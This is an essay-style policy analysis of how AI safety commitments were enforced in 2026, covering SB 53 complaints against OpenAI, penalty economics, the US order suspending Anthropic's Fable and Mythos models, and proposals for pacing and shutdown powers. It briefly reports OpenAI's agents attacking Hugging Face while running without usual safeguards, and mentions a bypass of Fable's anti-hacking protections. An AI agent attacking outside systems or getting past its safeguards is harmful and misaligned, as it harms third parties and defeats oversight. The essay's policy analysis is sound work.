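The most detailed public allegation under SB 53 comes from the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the group accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times that year. The *Frontier Governance Framework* describes risk tiers from one to three, but OpenAI had not published a tier in any category for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

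OpenAI had assessed all three under the *Preparedness Framework*, and its system card rated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity (OpenAI, 2026). The Midas Project objects that this older framework has no category for loss of control, a danger that OpenAI's own agents had just made more apparent. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices matched particular legal requirements.

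OpenAI wrote in the framework that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it defined no tiers for harmful manipulation. This is looser than Forlini's description of the framework as a promise to give every model a tier in all four risk categories. OpenAI promised to publish details of its assessments when a model launches, but did not explicitly promise to publish the tier numbers. For cybersecurity, the missing number may not matter much, because the description of tier 3 closely resembles the Critical level that OpenAI did announce.

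The complaint is stronger on loss of control. OpenAI wrote that it currently estimates the severity and probability of this risk and reviews the tiers before accepting the remaining risk. SB 53 requires a summary of each catastrophic risk assessment made under the framework and its results. If OpenAI assessed loss of control, it had to publish a summary, and if it skipped the assessment, it may have broken its own framework. OpenAI could answer that the alignment tests in Astra's system card were that summary, and a court would have to decide whether they were enough.

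An earlier dispute was also about wording. In February the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for cybersecurity, without safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI said these safeguards were needed only if the model could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed the model could not, but admitted it had no definitive test for this. It also called its own framework's wording "ambiguous".

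That defence is awkward because the company wrote the rule itself, but it may work. Three months later, OpenAI published the new, heavily qualified framework. The timing does not show that the dispute prompted it, since OpenAI also had to meet European rules.

California had announced no fine or lawsuit under SB 53 by early December 2026, and no court had ruled on whether a developer had broken the law. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it would not confirm or deny any investigation, so the lack of public action does not mean officials have rejected the complaints.

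### Promises as advertising

A company may face legal trouble for breaking a public promise even where no AI law applies. American consumer protection law prohibits businesses from misleading customers about things that affect their choices, and federal regulators have long used it against companies that broke their own privacy policies. A developer that advertised safeguards it had never built would run a similar risk. The law works best against specific factual claims. It would be hard to use against a company that promised to "strongly consider" a pause, or one that openly withdrew a promise before acting against it.

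In June 2026, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI. The complaint alleges many violations of the state's deceptive practices law and focuses on harm to children (Whitford, 2026, *Florida first US state to sue OpenAI, alleging deception*). It opens by disputing OpenAI's web page on parental controls (Florida Attorney General, 2026, *Complaint*). The case may help establish how far courts will hold AI companies to their public statements, but it is not mainly about catastrophic risk.

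After the Hugging Face attack, 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI in August, according to *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). The letter (Iowa Attorney General, 2026) criticised OpenAI for running the agents without its usual safeguards and failing to confirm that the test environment was isolated. Alabama then issued a subpoena, according to *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). A subpoena can force a company to hand over evidence that no scorecard could obtain, but opening an investigation is far from finding that OpenAI broke the law.

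### Ten minutes of revenue

California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation equals about ten minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year. Even if a court found a separate violation for each tier missing from the three releases the Midas Project identified, excluding manipulation, the nine violations would cost at most $9 million, or about an hour and a half of revenue.

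To deter a breach, the expected penalty has to exceed what the company gains from it. Suppose a new model would raise this company's revenue by 10%, or roughly $14 million a day. If finishing a safeguard would delay the release by a single day, skipping it would bring in almost 14 times the maximum penalty, so the company would come out ahead even if it were certain to get caught. (Revenue overstates the gain, because running the model also costs money, but the gap is far too large for that to matter much.)

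The EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual revenue would be $1.5 billion for the same company, or 11 days of revenue and 1,500 times California's limit. A 27-day delay, the time between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and its release, would cost about $370 million on the same assumption. The EU fine would deter the company from avoiding that delay if the chance of paying the full amount were above 25%. A chance that high is possible for a missing document but optimistic for a skipped internal test, and regulators rarely impose the maximum.

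California's penalty may still be enough to get companies to publish system cards and other documents that cost little to produce. A finding that a company had broken the law could also frighten investors and customers far more than the fine. But an executive could treat $1 million as a fee, as parents in Haifa did with daycare fines for late pickup.

### The power to stop a release

In June 2026, the US government showed how much faster it could act when it could cut off access to a model. Accounts of the episode differ, mainly because some focus on Fable 5 and others mention only a ban on foreign users. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos or Fable models. The requirement applied worldwide and covered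 Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

The order did not ban American users, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to disable both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers to comply. On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners, but only for Mythos 5. The controls lasted 18 days. The department ended them for both models on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic had added safeguards.

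OpenAI also limited its first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, which DW describes as a government request.

The government was apparently worried about a way of bypassing Fable's protections against misuse for hacking. It did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a safety commitment. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen revealed only minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that if regulators withdrew every model with a similar weakness, almost nobody could release a frontier model.

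The order's legal basis is also doubtful. Mayer Brown notes that the department's own published opinions had treated remote use of software as outside export controls, and that an Anthropic customer had sued to overturn the order. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of the law unprecedented.

The episode is good evidence that a government can make a leading developer withdraw its best model within hours. The order had serious defects as a safety rule, because Anthropic could not have known beforehand what standard to meet. A company that cannot tell what will trigger an order has no particular reason to keep one promise rather than another. In its statement, Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

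Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed similar rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November 2026. His plan would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block dangerous training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. His plan would bind every leading American developer at once, which addresses Anthropic's complaint that stopping alone achieves little.

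California may move in the same direction. According to Random Lengths News, Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations on 18 November for the state to set the baseline standards itself, require independent testing throughout development and gain the power to shut down a model in an emergency. The state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors. The proposals revive ideas that failed before. Newsom vetoed a 2024 bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, and CSIS found no such requirement in the newer state bills it examined.

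In September, the legislators who wrote the binding AI laws in California, New York and Illinois asked AI companies to negotiate a voluntary pacing agreement among themselves, with independent verification. They did not want to wait for stronger laws because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

### Objections to binding rules

Enforcing companies' own promises gives them a reason to promise less. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called SB 53's standard low because a company only has to choose a plan, describe it honestly and follow it. OpenAI's framework contains the kind of qualifications one would expect lawyers to write under such a law. But companies made vague promises before the law existed, and Stelling and colleagues gave frameworks low scores before it took effect. Minimum standards set by the state would largely solve the problem, since a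 company could no longer reduce its legal risk by weakening its own framework.

Fixed standards may soon be out of date. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) similarly presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. SB 53 does have one fixed standard, its computing threshold, which may already be a weakness. Critics of SB 1047 warned that a fixed threshold could miss smaller models that became dangerous through more efficient training (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). California's technology department must now recommend each year whether to update the definition that sets the threshold, but only the legislature can change it.

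Small companies have less to fear from the current laws than some critics suggest. Under SB 53, a developer with less than $500 million in revenue does not need a framework and is not subject to the $1 million penalty. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI company, argues that the extra monitoring OpenAI wants could burden newer developers and create a "moat" around established ones (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). His argument would be strong if California extended those duties to small firms. The current exemption creates the opposite danger, because a well-funded laboratory with little revenue could build a very capable model and escape most of the law.

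Regulatory capture could also produce rules that are too weak, and most of the industry influence visible so far has made laws milder. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that lobbying weakened SB 53, and CSIS observes that the bills that passed were modest and resembled what companies already did. OpenAI, however, lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 and asked for a stricter version a year later, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Kimura thought the new request could both protect the public and hold back competitors. Axios reported that White House adviser David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture".

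The federal government could also override the state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and his administration wants a light national law to replace them. A company that expects this has less reason to spend money complying with SB 53.

Developers abroad are the hardest problem for any single government. The EU's rules apply to any company that offers a model in Europe, wherever it is based, so a large foreign company that wants European customers has a reason to comply. A developer that publishes its weights and has no European business has little to lose from a fine, and regulators cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. The American order against Anthropic did not slow foreign developers. Domestic rules are still useful, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running at an American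 company. But a long compulsory halt in one country would give developers elsewhere time to catch up, so the case for a halt depends on how far behind they are and whether their governments would agree to something similar.
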